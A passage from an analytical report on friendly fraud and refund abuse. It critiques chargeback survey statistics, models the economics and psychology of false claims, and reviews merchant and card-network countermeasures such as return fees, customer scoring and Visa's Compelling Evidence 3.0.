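The most recently circulated figure for card disputes is 43.8%, from Chargebacks911's *2026 Chargeback Field Report* (2026). Chargebacks911, which contests chargebacks on merchants' behalf, asked more than 250 merchants to estimate what percentage of the chargebacks filed against them were caused by friendly fraud, and averaged the answers of those who felt able to give one. Its definition of friendly fraud includes accidents and bank errors. Digital Transactions' *Nearly 44% of Chargebacks Are Labeled Friendly Fraud, Finds a Chargebacks911 Report* (2026) states this average estimate as fact, saying that friendly fraud "accounts for 43.8% of total chargebacks".

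Chargebacks911's summary of the same survey gives a figure of about 50%. The company considers the merchants too optimistic, citing 75% from Visa and 86% from its own data. But merchants hire a company like this because they have a problem with friendly fraud, so the 86% may not be representative of other merchants. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 highlights gap in friendly fraud estimates* (2026) notes that the company itself warned that the datasets aren't directly comparable.

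Its figure for the trend also leaves out merchants that saw no change. Friendly fraud had increased over three years for 73.7% of merchants "among those reporting a change". If half of all merchants had seen no change, only 37% of the total would have seen an increase. The merchants also put refund abuse at 27.1% of returns, three times the National Retail Federation's rate for fraud, but they counted as abuse any request that their policies wouldn't normally allow.

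Cost estimates vary just as much, depending on what they include. Chargebacks911's chief executive says that merchants lose more than four dollars for each dollar disputed, and the report cites an estimate of up to $4.61 by the data company LexisNexis Risk Solutions. In the earlier headphones example, losing a $100 dispute left the seller $80 worse off before postage and time. Reaching $461 requires adding the general cost of fraud prevention, such as software and staff, which a merchant would still have to pay if there were one fewer false dispute.

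The payments company emerchantpay estimated that British consumers received £3.5 billion through friendly fraud in 12 months. Financial IT's *£3.5Bn Claimed by Friendly Fraudsters Over 12 Months* (2026) reports that 7.9 million people disputed a legitimate charge, that 6.5 million of them got money back, and that refunds came to £441 per claimant. The £3.5 billion is £441 multiplied by 7.9 million, which is right only if £441 is an average over all claimants, including the 1.4 million who received nothing. If it is the average for the 6.5 million who got money back, the total is about £2.9 billion. The article doesn't give a sample size, and the total includes people who failed to recognise a shop's name on their statement. The claimants would be about one UK adult in seven in a single year, whereas only about 10% of people in Mattei and van Wezel's consumer survey had *ever* knowingly made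 such a dispute.

### One survey, two headlines

Verifi, Visa's dispute-services company, has published opposite accounts of the same survey. Its *First-party misuse continues to rise* says that 62% of merchants saw friendly fraud increase from the previous year. *The evolution of first-party misuse* (Witten, 2025), on Verifi's blog, reports "significant declines" in such attacks and credits better tools with improvements in fraud generally. Both cite the Merchant Risk Council's *2025 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2025), which surveyed 1,082 merchants in 38 countries in October and November 2024. The council is a merchants' association, and its report lists Verifi and another Visa business as sponsors of the research.

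The two statements can both be true, because the decline is in the share of merchants that encountered any friendly fraud during the year, while the 62% is the share that said their rate of it had gone up. The report puts friendly fraud among five threats that each affected between a third and a half of merchants, so 62% of *all* merchants can hardly have seen an increase. The figure presumably covers a smaller group, such as merchants that had experienced friendly fraud.

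The share of merchants affected and the share of those seeing an increase don't show whether total cases rose or fell. Suppose 50 merchants out of 100 had ten cases each last year, and only 40 of those had any this year. If 25 of the 40 had 12 cases each and the other 15 had six, then 62.5% of affected merchants saw an increase, while the total fell from 500 cases to 390. If the 25 had 30 cases each, the percentage would be the same, but the total would have risen to 840.

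The share of merchants reporting an increase changes little from year to year. It was 60% in the 2024 edition of the *Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (Visa Acceptance Solutions) and 64% in the latest, 2026 edition (Merchant Risk Council, 2026), while the average number of different kinds of attack per merchant fell from 4.2 to 3.7. The 2026 edition describes itself as research on merchants' perceptions, and that description fits the earlier editions too.

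### A hundred disputes

Even a better-designed survey would rely on merchants, who don't know what their customers were thinking. Merchants have to classify their losses from order records and a reason code, and one that has just lost $100 may be slow to blame its own service. Some of the losses may not involve a dishonest customer at all, since roughly a quarter of Chargebacks911's merchants reported collusion by their own employees.

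Imagine an online shop that receives 100 disputes and, unlike any real shop, knows the truth about each. The numbers are invented.

| What happened | Disputes | Lies only | Adding confusion | Adding poor service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The goods never came, or the shop charged twice | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The shop handled a complaint late or badly, so the buyer went to the bank | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
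| The buyer forgot or didn't recognise the charge, or a relative made it | 28 | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| The buyer lied | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **Friendly fraud rate** | | **12%** | **40%** | **60%** |

The rate is at least 40% under Visa's definition, and higher if some of the badly handled complaints were about quality. Under a definition that requires intent, it is 12%. A real shop would also misclassify some cases. If it mistook ten of the theft victims for customers lying about their own purchases, the broadest rate would rise to 70%. If it believed half of the customers who falsely claimed that a thief had used their card, the narrowest would fall to 6%.

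A company that sells prevention tools has a commercial reason to publish the 60% figure rather than the 12%. The higher figure may still be closer to the truth, because merchants can't count fraud they don't notice.

### What the payment records show

The best independent evidence is old, covering October 2013 to September 2014. It comes from *Chargebacks* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan, 2016), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City working paper based on records collected from companies that process card payments for merchants. These companies handled more than 20% by value of US purchases on credit cards and on debit or prepaid cards used without a PIN.

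Merchants received chargebacks on only 16 of every 100,000 Visa and Mastercard purchases, worth $65 of every $100,000 spent. Rates were significantly higher for online and telephone sales than for sales in person. If the same overall rate by value held for all Visa and Mastercard purchases in the country, an estimated $3,243 billion in 2014, chargebacks came to about $2.1 billion a year. Friendly fraud consisted of some of those chargebacks, plus any false claims that banks paid themselves without starting a chargeback.

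The records can't show how large a part abuse plays in chargebacks. About half of the chargebacks carried a fraud code, but that code is based on what the cardholder says, so it covers both theft victims and cardholders who lie. Merchants bore the loss in 70% to 80% of cases, but they also lose the cases they don't contest, so this figure doesn't measure how many claims were valid.

The 2014 rates are a poor guide to today's level because much has changed since. The Kansas City Fed (2025) found that on the networks that carry most online debit payments, the value of purchases made without the card present grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021. A follow-up study, *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018), found that after US banks moved to chip cards, fraud chargebacks on remote purchases rose for some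 kinds of merchant but fell overall. The researchers thought the overall fall was probably due to gaps in their data. The 2014 rates do still show that a high share of chargebacks can be a very small share of purchases.

### Valid claims that nobody pays

Buyers also lose money when they don't make claims they are entitled to, or when a shop or bank wrongly refuses a claim. There is much less evidence on these losses, partly because few companies have a reason to collect it. Merchants do track the share of honest orders that their fraud filters reject, which the trade calls the "customer insult" rate. The National Retail Federation reports no equivalent rate for honest returns.

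The federation's consumer survey hints that some shoppers keep goods they are unhappy with. In it, 42% of respondents chose "Return Avoider" as their "returns personality", which the federation glossed as "Keeps it, complains later". The survey covered only people who had returned something within the year, so it leaves out those who never return anything. ConsumerAffairs reports that 36% of consumers say they won't return an item if there is a fee. Some of these unreturned goods are presumably purchases the buyer regrets, for which the shop owes only what its policy promises, but others must be faulty.

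Cardholders bear some card fraud losses themselves. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, found that after the switch to chip cards, the rate of fraud losses on one large class of in-person debit payments fell for issuers but rose for merchants and cardholders. The figures don't separate cardholders whose bank refused their claim from those who reported the theft late or never noticed it.

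There is also a little evidence about wrongful suspicion. The Paypers cites a British Retail Consortium review in which banks examined cases of suspected first-party fraud. In 83% of them, the banks either confirmed evidence of fraud or found enough to justify investigating further, so the figure could include many cases that later proved innocent. In the other 17%, the banks apparently found too little to pursue, and a retailer acting on suspicion alone might have turned away an honest customer.

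Customers with valid claims may leave more money unclaimed than other customers obtain through false claims. Suppose a shop sells 100 pairs of $100 headphones and ten are faulty. If four of the ten buyers with faulty pairs never ask for a refund and two other customers lie to get one, the shop loses $200 to false claims but keeps $400 that it would have refunded.

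## Why most customers do not abuse these protections

A buyer who receives a $100 pair of headphones and reports the parcel missing has a fair chance of getting the $100 back for a few minutes' work. Yet only about 10% of the consumers in Mattei and van Wezel's survey admitted to ever knowingly disputing a valid charge. Jochen Wirtz's textbook chapter *Design Complaint Handling and Service Recovery Strategies* (2024) quotes the president of TARP, a firm that studies complaints, who put "premeditated rip-offs" at 1% to 2% of customers in most organisations. The quotation doesn't explain how TARP measured this. Admission rates were much higher in the National Retail Federation's survey, but even there about a quarter of shoppers or fewer admitted to any one trick.

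### When a false claim pays

Ignoring everything except money and discomfort, a false claim pays when

(1 − p)R > c + m + pF.

This expands the earlier condition for a false claim. R is still the refund, but c is now the cost of filing and m is the discomfort of lying, both of which the claimant bears whether or not the claim succeeds. The expected penalty k becomes p(R + F), where p is the chance that the shop or bank checks the claim and F is what a claimant who is caught loses besides the refund, such as an account with the shop.

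Solving for p gives the rate of checking below which lying pays:

p < (R − c − m) / (R + F).

Suppose R and F are both $100. Someone whose c and m add up to $60 will make a false claim only if p is below 40/200, or 20%. Someone with almost no scruples, whose c and m add up to $10, will make one if p is below 45%. If c and m add up to $100 or more, the person won't make a false claim even if nobody ever checks.

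The formula assumes that every check exposes the lie, which is optimistic for missing parcels. If only half of checks succeed, the shop has to check 40% of claims to get the same effect as checking 20% with perfect checks. People also act on their own guess about p, and most cannot know the real figure.

For small claims, the real chance of getting caught (p) is often low, since a card issuer may pay without investigating. If p is 5%, the expected penalty is 0.05 × $200 = $10. For someone who understood this and still didn't lie to get $100, the effort of claiming (c) and the dislike of lying (m) must together amount to at least $90. Filling in a form is rarely that much trouble, so most people either greatly overestimate the risk or strongly dislike lying.

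### Why a bigger refund doesn't tempt more people

According to the formula, a larger refund should produce more false claims. If a hotel offers dissatisfied guests a refund on a $100 room, a guest with a c and m of $60 has no reason to lie for a 10% refund, but will lie for a full one when p is below 20%.

Wirtz and Kum (2004), in *Consumer cheating on service guarantees*, found in all three of their studies that the size of the possible gain made no difference to cheating. According to Wirtz's chapter, people who won't cheat for a 10% refund won't cheat for a full refund either.

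This would fit the formula if few people have a c and m between $10 and $100. Some customers may hardly mind lying, while most of the others wouldn't do it for any sum a hotel is likely to refund. It would also fit if m grows with R, because a bigger lie feels worse. Either way, a shop that halves its refunds shouldn't expect to halve the number of false claims. Wirtz concludes that firms can offer full money-back guarantees without much extra cheating. That seems reasonable for hotel rooms and restaurant meals, but less safe for a $1,000 tablet, since REKK's customers were willing to pay a professional to get one refunded.

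Some people do respond to the size of the gain, even though the average does not show it. Wirtz and Kum measured Machiavellianism, a personality trait that involves readiness to manipulate others. People who scored high cheated more in general, and the size of the gain affected their cheating in combination with how easy the guarantee was to invoke, and with whether they meant to buy again.

Intending to buy again reduced cheating in all three studies. This fits the formula, because a customer who wants to come back has more to lose. If exclusion from a favourite shop raises F from $100 to $300, the customer whose c and m total $60 stops lying once p reaches 10%, half the earlier threshold. The customer may also feel worse about deceiving a shop they like, which would raise m instead. Satisfied customers cheated less too, which is easier to explain by m than by F. Buyers who dispute a charge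 through their bank don't have to deal with the shop, so both effects are probably weaker for them.

### The discomfort of lying

*The Dishonesty of Honest People* (Mazar, Amir and Ariely, 2008) gives the best-known account of m. It argues that people want both to gain from cheating and to think of themselves as honest, so they cheat only as much as they can excuse to themselves. In the paper's experiments, people solved number puzzles for money, and some could overstate their score undetected. These people typically claimed a few extra puzzles, far fewer than they could have. Paying more per puzzle did not make them cheat more, much as Wirtz and Kum had found with guarantees.

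Parts of this research are now in doubt. In one of the original experiments, people who first tried to recall the Ten Commandments didn't cheat at all. In 2018 Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a replication with more than 4,600 people in 19 laboratories and found no detectable effect from the reminder. Mazar and Ariely also wrote a 2012 paper with three others on signing insurance forms at the top. The journal retracted it in 2021 after other researchers found strong evidence that someone had fabricated data in it.

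The finding that people lie less than they could doesn't depend on those studies. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 experiments with more than 44,000 participants. The typical participant rolled a die in private and received more money for reporting a higher number. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and raising the stakes from a few cents to $50 made almost no difference. Lying in these experiments took no paperwork and the only loss was to the researcher's budget, so c, p and F were all close to zero. That leaves m, and perhaps some worry about looking like a liar, as reasons to tell the truth.

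How far morality restrains people depends on the situation. In *Satisfaction Guaranteed*, Andreoni ran a market game in which sellers could offer a money-back guarantee that nobody enforced. Sellers who offered one delivered goods of about the same quality as sellers bound by an enforced guarantee, so the promise seems to have influenced them. But they honoured only 17% of buyers' refund requests. The game tested the honesty of sellers, and buyers may behave differently.

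Wirtz also reports that customers cheat large firms more often than small ones, because they think large firms can easily afford it, and that one-time customers cheat more than loyal ones. Customers who feel unfairly treated are much more likely to take advantage of a firm's attempts to put things right. Wirtz and Janet McColl-Kennedy (2010) drew similar conclusions from research that included real customer claims, which is better evidence than opinions alone. Joosten and Horváth (2025), in *Unfounded Versus Dishonest Complaints*, object that the two graduate students who judged those claims may not have known what counts as a fault in a particular trade.

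A short message from a shop can apparently make customers less inclined to file a false claim. Joosten (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Deterrence Tactics to Reduce Illegitimate Complaining*, asked Dutch volunteers to imagine renting a car in Spain and planning to invent engine trouble to get a discount. Just before the imagined claim, some read a message meant to discourage lying, while a control group read a reminder to leave the keys in the car. On a scale from 1 to 5, the control group's intention to make the claim averaged 2.58. The average was 1.72 among people who read that the rental company was a hard-working family business, and between 1.94 and 2.05 among those who read messages about the law, the harm to staff or their own honesty. A message saying that no customer had ever made a false complaint lowered the average to 2.21, but that drop was small enough to be due to chance.

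Joosten also tested whether a message works better if it addresses the person's own excuse, such as "everyone exaggerates sometimes", and found no added benefit. He concluded that the messages simply bring back discomfort that people had put aside.

These results probably overstate what a real shop would achieve. The volunteers found the scenario rather unrealistic, and nobody had any money at stake. Joosten dropped anyone who asked for no discount, so the most honest people were missing. He also dropped 80 people who couldn't identify the message they had read. That left only 41 people in the legal-warning group, compared with 86 in the largest group. If the groups started out about equal, he excluded roughly half of the people who saw the legal warning, and they may have been the ones who paid least attention to it.

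### The risk of being caught

Raising p deters more than raising F by the same proportion, because a claimant who is caught also loses the refund. With R and F at $100 and p at 10%, the expected cost of being caught is 0.1 × $200 = $20. Doubling F raises it to $30, while doubling p raises it to $40. Joosten and Horváth give similar advice on psychological grounds, citing earlier work by Mazar and Ariely. They suggest telling customers that trained investigators examine complaints, rather than threatening a $100 fine. The psychological argument is less settled than the arithmetic, however, and they also note a competing theory that fear of punishment is what deters people.

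Joosten and Horváth studied a setting where p is close to 100%. They read 226 cases about kitchens, floors and furniture from a Dutch arbitration service, which sends an independent expert to inspect the product. The experts and researchers judged 217 of the 601 complaints in these cases (36%) to be unfounded. The paper's claim that a majority of complaints are unfounded is based on the share of cases with at least one unfounded complaint, which was 51%.

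Most of the 217 unfounded complaints looked honest. In 111, the customer had mistaken a normal feature for a fault, such as the lighter and darker patches that form in some good carpets as people walk on them. In another 76, the customer exaggerated a real problem, and the experts couldn't tell whether this was deliberate. One man said that a very large number of his floor tiles sounded hollow, but the expert found only one. In the remaining 30, the customer blamed the seller for damage that the customer had probably caused, such as cracks in a glass table after six years of use. Even these customers might have been honest, because someone else, such as a cleaner, could have caused the damage without telling them. Between 30 and 106 of the 601 complaints (5% to 18%) were therefore likely to be lies.

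That range can't be applied to ordinary refund requests. These disputes averaged €6,600 and involved about a year of letters followed by nine months of arbitration. Someone planning to lie has little reason to start a dispute if they expect an expert to visit. As Joosten and Horváth acknowledge, the share of dishonest complaints may well be higher among those that never go beyond the shop.

### Paperwork and delay

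The filing cost c is the same for true and false claims. A buyer whose headphones are broken spends the same hour on hold as one who is pretending. Wirtz lists effort among the main reasons most dissatisfied customers never complain, along with not knowing where to complain, finding it unpleasant and doubting that it will work. Those who do complain tend to be better educated and have higher incomes.

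This makes paperwork an unannounced limit on claims. Suppose a delivery company owes a $5 credit for each of 10,000 late parcels. Paying every credit would cost $50,000, but if the form is so tedious that only one customer in ten fills it in, the company pays $5,000. It doesn't have to refuse anyone or admit to a limit, and it can set its prices on the assumption that most people won't claim. Joosten and Horváth mention that firms could offer vouchers to reduce what dishonest complaints cost them, because people often forget to use them. Honest customers forget them too, so vouchers would also reduce the compensation they receive.

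Paperwork can discourage honest customers more than dishonest ones. Suppose a claim for a $25 item has a 90% chance of being paid, which makes it worth $22.50. An honest buyer who has never filed a claim needs an hour, which they value at $25, so they give up. A practised liar who knows the form and feels no discomfort needs only $10 worth of time, and comes out $12.50 ahead on average if the shop does nothing worse than refuse a bad claim. Economists have long argued that an inconvenient procedure can be useful if the people who most deserve the money are also the most willing to put up with it. That is plausible when the deserving are in urgent need, but a buyer with broken headphones doesn't value $25 any more than a liar does.

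The best evidence that hassle deters valid claims comes from disability benefits rather than shopping. In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied areas of the United States where the Social Security Administration had closed its local office, which made it harder to apply. The number of people receiving disability benefits fell by 16%, with the largest effects among applicants with moderately severe conditions and little education. These benefits are worth far more than a refund, so people probably give up on refunds more easily.

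Adding paperwork may also backfire. A customer who has spent an hour being passed between departments may feel unfairly treated, and customers who feel that way are more willing to cheat. If so, the paperwork raises c but lowers m, so false claims could rise or fall, and the effect on valid claims can only be bad.

Card disputes seem to be getting easier to file. Mastercard's *What is first-party fraud, and why is it so hard to tackle?* (2024, updated 2026) summarises a 2026 white paper by Mastercard and the research firm Javelin, in which 77% of retailers said that disputing a transaction had become too easy, and 83% of card issuers said that growing awareness of the process was driving up chargebacks. Mastercard adds that more customers now go to their bank without contacting the shop, even when the shop has a generous return policy.

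Retailers lose money on disputes and Mastercard sells tools to prevent them, so both have reason to find disputing too easy. The survey percentages measure opinion, not how long a dispute takes. It is still believable that disputing has become easier, since tapping a button in a banking app takes less effort than writing a letter. Easier disputes also help people with valid claims, including those who used to give up. More disputes need not mean more lies, because some people dispute charges by mistake. Mastercard cites separate research in which 48% of consumers had disputed at least one charge that they later realised was legitimate.

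### The guest who claimed seventeen times

Hampton Inn, an American hotel chain, promised guests a free night if they weren't satisfied. Its staff noticed that one guest had used the guarantee on each of his last 17 stays. An executive phoned to ask where he liked to stay, and he named Hampton Inn. When the executive mentioned the refunds, he said they were the reason. Wirtz, who retells the story from a 1997 book, adds that the man was a truck driver with a fixed daily allowance for accommodation, so he could presumably keep whatever he didn't spend.

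You can't see customers like him in an average. Suppose that out of 1,000 customers, ten make 17 false claims each and the other 990 make none. The shop receives 170 false claims, as many as if 170 customers had each lied once. A reminder about honesty might stop many of those 170 occasional liars, but it would probably not stop the ten regular ones. The shop could quickly find the ten by keeping a record of past claims, though this wouldn't catch people who lied only once. Wirtz cites one company where 1% of the customers who bought five or more items sent back at least 90% of their purchases, though customers can return a lot without lying.

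Some research on individual cheats relies on consumers' own recollections, and Joosten and Horváth point out that people have good reasons not to confess. They include Harris (2008), *Fraudulent Return Proclivity*, among these studies. Harris defined fraudulent returning as taking goods back while knowing that this breaks the shop's rules or the law. This includes returning used goods that still work, so it covers wardrobing as well as lies about a parcel. Harris (2010), *Fraudulent consumer returns*, also examined this practice and how it exploits shops' return policies.

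Interviews can also make cheating look more common than it is. Lloyd Harris and Kate Reynolds interviewed 106 managers, staff and customers of hotels, restaurants and bars in 2004, and 20% of the customers described writing dishonest letters to get compensation. That is only about six of 29 customers, and the researchers had deliberately looked for people with experience of bad behaviour.

Watching what people do doesn't show why they do it either. Joosten and Horváth describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately overpaid cashiers and concluded that the many who kept the extra money were dishonest. Rabinowitz and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993 but sometimes underpaid instead. Many cashiers didn't notice the underpayment either, so at least some of those who kept the extra money had probably miscounted.

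### Which terms depend on a human claimant

The refund R is the same whoever files the claim. The shop or bank mostly determines p, the chance of a check, although a claimant can raise it by filing often or writing an implausible story. The other three terms depend on the assumption that the person who wants the money also does the work, tells the lie and suffers the consequences.

Filing a claim mostly takes a person's time and patience (c), and software that fills in the forms removes most of that effort. Whoever tells the lie feels the discomfort m. An AI purchasing agent has no self-image to protect in the sense that Mazar and colleagues meant, though its developer may have trained it not to make false statements, and a user who never sees the claim may feel little responsibility for it. The user still bears the penalty F, because the shop closes the user's account. This penalty restrains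 the agent only if its instructions or training make it weigh the loss of the account.

If the earlier $60 consists of $20 for the filing cost c and $40 for the discomfort m, and R and F are still $100 each, that person lies only if the chance of a check is below 20%. Without the filing cost, the threshold rises to 30%. Without the discomfort as well, it rises to 50%, so the shop would have to catch half of all false claims to make them unprofitable.

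## How merchants, platforms and card networks responded

A shop can reduce false and opportunistic claims by making its refund policy less generous, charging for refunds, turning some customers away or demanding better evidence. In the formula from the previous section, a less generous policy or a fee reduces the refund R, excluding customers raises the penalty F, and better evidence raises the chance p of detecting a lie. Merchants have tried all four measures, which have also affected honest buyers.

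### The end of returns without a time limit

REI, an American outdoor retail co-operative, used to accept returns of any age. *REI adds time limit to return policy* (Martinez, 2013) describes a mother who returned a stroller because her children had outgrown it, and a climber who admitted returning counterfeit REI gear from China for cash. Customers called the shop "Rental Equipment Inc." In June 2013 REI limited returns to one year, or 30 days for goods from its online outlet, but still accepted defective products of any age.

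REI's head of retail, Tim Spangler, said that returns of goods more than a year old were growing faster than any other kind. The company's profit had fallen 4% to $29 million the year before, but Martinez gives no figure for how much of the drop was due to these returns. Spangler told SGB Online that the abuse had made it hard to protect profits while paying members their annual dividend. He suspected that social media had spread the word. He also admitted that REI had contributed, because some cashiers told customers they could return anything at any time, although the guarantee had never covered ordinary wear.

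L.L.Bean, a Maine clothing and outdoor company, followed in February 2018. It limited most returns to one year with proof of purchase, but promised to keep replacing products with manufacturing defects after that. CBS News' *L.L. Bean Dropping Unlimited Returns Policy To 'Reduce Abuse And Fraud'*, an Associated Press report, describes people returning boots they had found at yard sales and in rubbish bins. Someone also returned a shirt with the chairman's name in it, which he had given to charity.

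L.L. Bean said it had lost $250 million in five years on returned goods it classed as "destroy quality", meaning fit only for landfill. This category describes the condition of the goods rather than the customer's motive, so it could include boots that fell apart in their first winter. *L.L. Bean Sued For Ditching its Lifetime Return Policy* (Price, 2018) gives the same $250 million as the cost of "bogus" returns, which the company put at roughly 15% of the total.

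Both retailers then described a percentage of returns as if it were a percentage of customers. Outside's *L.L. Bean Tightens Generous Return Policy* reports that a spokesperson said the change wouldn't affect the 85% of customers who weren't abusing the policy. At REI, 90% of returns came within a year, and Spangler concluded that the limit wouldn't affect 90% of customers. Someone clearing out an attic makes many returns, so the share of customers who abused the policy was probably smaller than these figures suggest. But the limits may also have affected many customers who valued the guarantee without ever using it.

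Spangler pointed to Costco, which in 2007 limited returns of electronics to 90 days because customers were swapping televisions for newer models. He said complaints died down within three months and Costco's business didn't suffer. Several American card issuers have also withdrawn price protection, a promise to refund the difference if an item's price fell after purchase.

### Charging for returns

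Other shops still accept returns but charge for them. The Business of Fashion reports that Zara began charging for online orders returned by post in 2022, with a £2 fee in the UK from April and a $4 fee in the US later that year. Returns to its shops stayed free. H&M followed in 2023. According to Modern Retail's *'We were getting crushed'* (2025), the share of US retailers that charge for returns rose from 66% to 72% in a year. About a third of merchants said they had introduced or raised fees because of economic uncertainty, so abuse was not the only reason.

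Chu, Gerstner and Hess (1998), in *Partial Refunds or Money-Back Guarantees?*, worked out when a seller should keep part of the price. They had in mind customers who buy a tent for one trip or a laptop for exam week. In their model, a customer who likes the product still sends it back if

R − c > (1 − t)v,

where R and c are again the refund and the trouble of claiming it, v is the product's full value to the customer and t is the share of that value the customer uses up before returning it. A wedding dress has a t close to 1. The seller can't tell these customers from those whom the product didn't suit, so it has to set one price and one refund for everybody.

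Let q be the chance that the product suits a customer, V the highest value that any customer places on it, and S what the seller can get for a returned item. Keeping part of the price pays when qtV is greater than S + c, and the best amount to keep is

(qtV − S − c) / 2.

The seller should keep more of the price of a returned item when the customer gets most of the benefit from a single use, and less when the item is easy to resell.

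Suppose the values customers place on a tent are spread evenly from $0 to $300, and the tent suits 80% of them. One trip uses up half its value, returning it involves $10 worth of trouble, and the shop can resell a returned tent for $50. Then qtV is $120, and the shop should keep $30. The table applies the model to 1,000 potential customers, with rounded numbers.

| | Full refund | Partial refund |
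|---|---|---|
| Price | $105 | $135 |
| Refund | $105 | $105 |
| Orders | 917 | 667 |
| Customers who keep the tent | 293 | 293 |
| Returns because the tent didn't suit | 183 | 133 |
| Opportunistic returns | 440 | 240 |

The refund is the same dollar amount under both policies, but the shop adds $30 to the price and doesn't refund it. This cuts opportunistic returns by almost half without losing any of the customers who keep their tents, though those customers pay $30 more. The 133 people whose tents didn't suit them also lose $30 each.

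Chu and colleagues call the higher price surprising, since one might expect a shop with a less generous policy to charge less. Under a full refund, raising the price also raises the refund, which attracts more people who only want to borrow the tent. The result depends on the strong assumptions that the seller has no competitors and that the goods cost nothing to make. *Service Cancellation and Competitive Refund Policy* finds that competition reduces the gain from partial refunds, which may help explain why they aren't universal. Partial refunds were already common in some trades in 1996, when Chu and colleagues found that 12 of 20 mail-order computer dealers charged restocking fees.

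A shop can also charge more for a return than the return costs it. Thiele, summarising research with two colleagues, says this can be the most profitable choice when shipping is cheap. The fee then brings in revenue from customers who return goods, including honest ones.

*The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions* (Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling, 2016) combines 21 earlier papers and provides the broadest evidence on generous return policies. On average, generous policies raised purchases more than they raised returns. Refunding more of the price and making returns easier both increased purchases. Accepting more kinds of goods, such as sale items, increased returns. Longer deadlines reduced returns, perhaps because people who feel no hurry keep putting off the return or grow attached to the goods.

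The finding on deadlines probably doesn't extend to unlimited guarantees, so it doesn't show that REI and L.L.Bean were wrong to end theirs. A shop that extends its deadline from 30 days to 90 doesn't invite people to return boots they have worn for ten years. The analysis also covers returns of every kind, so it can't show whether strict policies reduce abuse in particular.

Surveys suggest that some shops lose business when they charge for returns. PYMNTS's *Return Fees Mean Lost Business for 1/3 of Companies* reports that by 2023 fees had reduced returns, but a third of companies had lost customers after introducing them. Narvar's *Return Fees Are Costing You Loyal Shoppers* (2026) puts the share at 37% and reports that 24% saw sales fall. Narvar sells returns software, so it has an interest in persuading shops that simple fees are a mistake. The percentages don't show how many customers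 each shop lost, or whether those customers were the ones who returned nearly everything.

A return fee doesn't deter a customer who falsely claims a parcel never arrived, because such a claim doesn't involve a return. The fee might make lying slightly more attractive than an honest return.

### Scoring and banning customers

Shops can keep a generous policy for most people and restrict the customers they trust least. The head of Happy Returns told NRF that software can score each return by its timing and location and by the customer's return frequency and past behavior. Most people then get an immediate refund, while a few wait for an extra check. He wants retailers to pool their data, because a shop that looks only at its own returns may miss a pattern. But if one shop wrongly suspects a customer, pooled data could lead other shops to suspect them too.

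The Retail Equation, a company in California, has sold a scoring service to American chains for years. When a customer returns an item, shop staff scan their driving licence or other identification. The company's software then compares the return with the customer's earlier ones and recommends accepting it, accepting it with a warning or refusing it. In 2018 the Wall Street Journal described a Best Buy customer who returned three phone cases and was told that the shop would accept no more returns from him for a year.

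Customers can ask The Retail Equation for a copy of their return record, and the CFPB includes the company in its list of consumer reporting companies. Where the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies, a shop that refuses a return because of such a report must tell the customer which company supplied it. The customer can then dispute errors with that company, which normally has 30 days to investigate. Whether the Act covers return scores is open to argument. Even if it does, disputing errors won't help a customer whose honest returns were recorded accurately.

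Amazon closes accounts over returns. In 2016 the Guardian reported that a British customer who had bought 343 items and returned 37, some of them faulty, lost access to his gift card balance along with his account. Amazon has told reporters that customers can ask it to review a decision they believe is a mistake, but this means the company that imposed the ban also decides the appeal. European data protection law lets customers ask what information a shop holds about them, and gives them some rights to a human review of fully automated decisions if the effect on them is serious enough. It isn't clear that losing a shopping account would qualify.

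In October 2024, the online fashion retailer ASOS began deducting £3.95 from the refunds of British customers who return a lot, unless they keep at least £40 of the order. A frequent returner who orders a £35 shirt in three sizes and keeps one therefore pays the charge, even though this practice, known as bracketing, isn't abuse. ASOS has since closed some accounts as well. texfash's *Charging for Returns Won't Fix Fast Fashion's Structural Waste and Overproduction Model* predicted that ASOS's return charges would reduce bracketing, perhaps from four sizes to two, more than impulse buying.

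### Matching a disputed purchase to earlier ones

Card networks decide what evidence counts in a dispute, though they can't ban a shop's customers. Since 15 April 2023, Visa has given merchants a way to respond when a cardholder denies making an online purchase. *Compelling Evidence 3.0 Merchant Readiness* (2023) sets out the procedure.

1. The merchant looks for two earlier purchases with the same card. They must be between 120 and 365 days old, and nobody may have reported them as fraud. Purchases in January and March would qualify. Visa's *Evolution of Compelling Evidence External FAQs* (2022) explains that earlier purchases must be old enough for the cardholder's time to dispute them to have run out.

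2. The merchant compares these purchases with the disputed one. At least two details must match across all three: the customer's login, delivery address, IP address or device. One of the two must be the IP address or the device, so a matching login and delivery address aren't enough.

3. The merchant sends the details, with a description of the goods. It can do this as soon as the cardholder questions the charge, through a service called Order Insight, and so prevent the dispute. Otherwise it sends them through its acquirer after the chargeback. It then has only one attempt, and Visa rejects incorrect or incomplete details.

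4. Visa's system checks the data and passes the case to the issuer, which has 30 days to respond. The issuer can accept the evidence or let the time run out. If it has evidence against the match, it can refuse and go to arbitration.

If the evidence stands, the issuer bears the loss instead of the merchant, unless it bills the cardholder.

The match shows that someone used a familiar device, not who used it. A teenager who buys headphones on a parent's laptop leaves the same traces as the parent. The match is much stronger evidence against a buyer who claims that a stranger across the country stole the card number.

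The rule also leaves large gaps. It doesn't help with new customers, who have no earlier purchases to match. Visa's *Evolution of Compelling Evidence* (2023) acknowledges that a shop selling annual subscriptions will rarely have two payments from the same customer within the period. The rule also covers only purchases that the cardholder denies making, so a dishonest cardholder who knows the rules can instead claim that the parcel never came.

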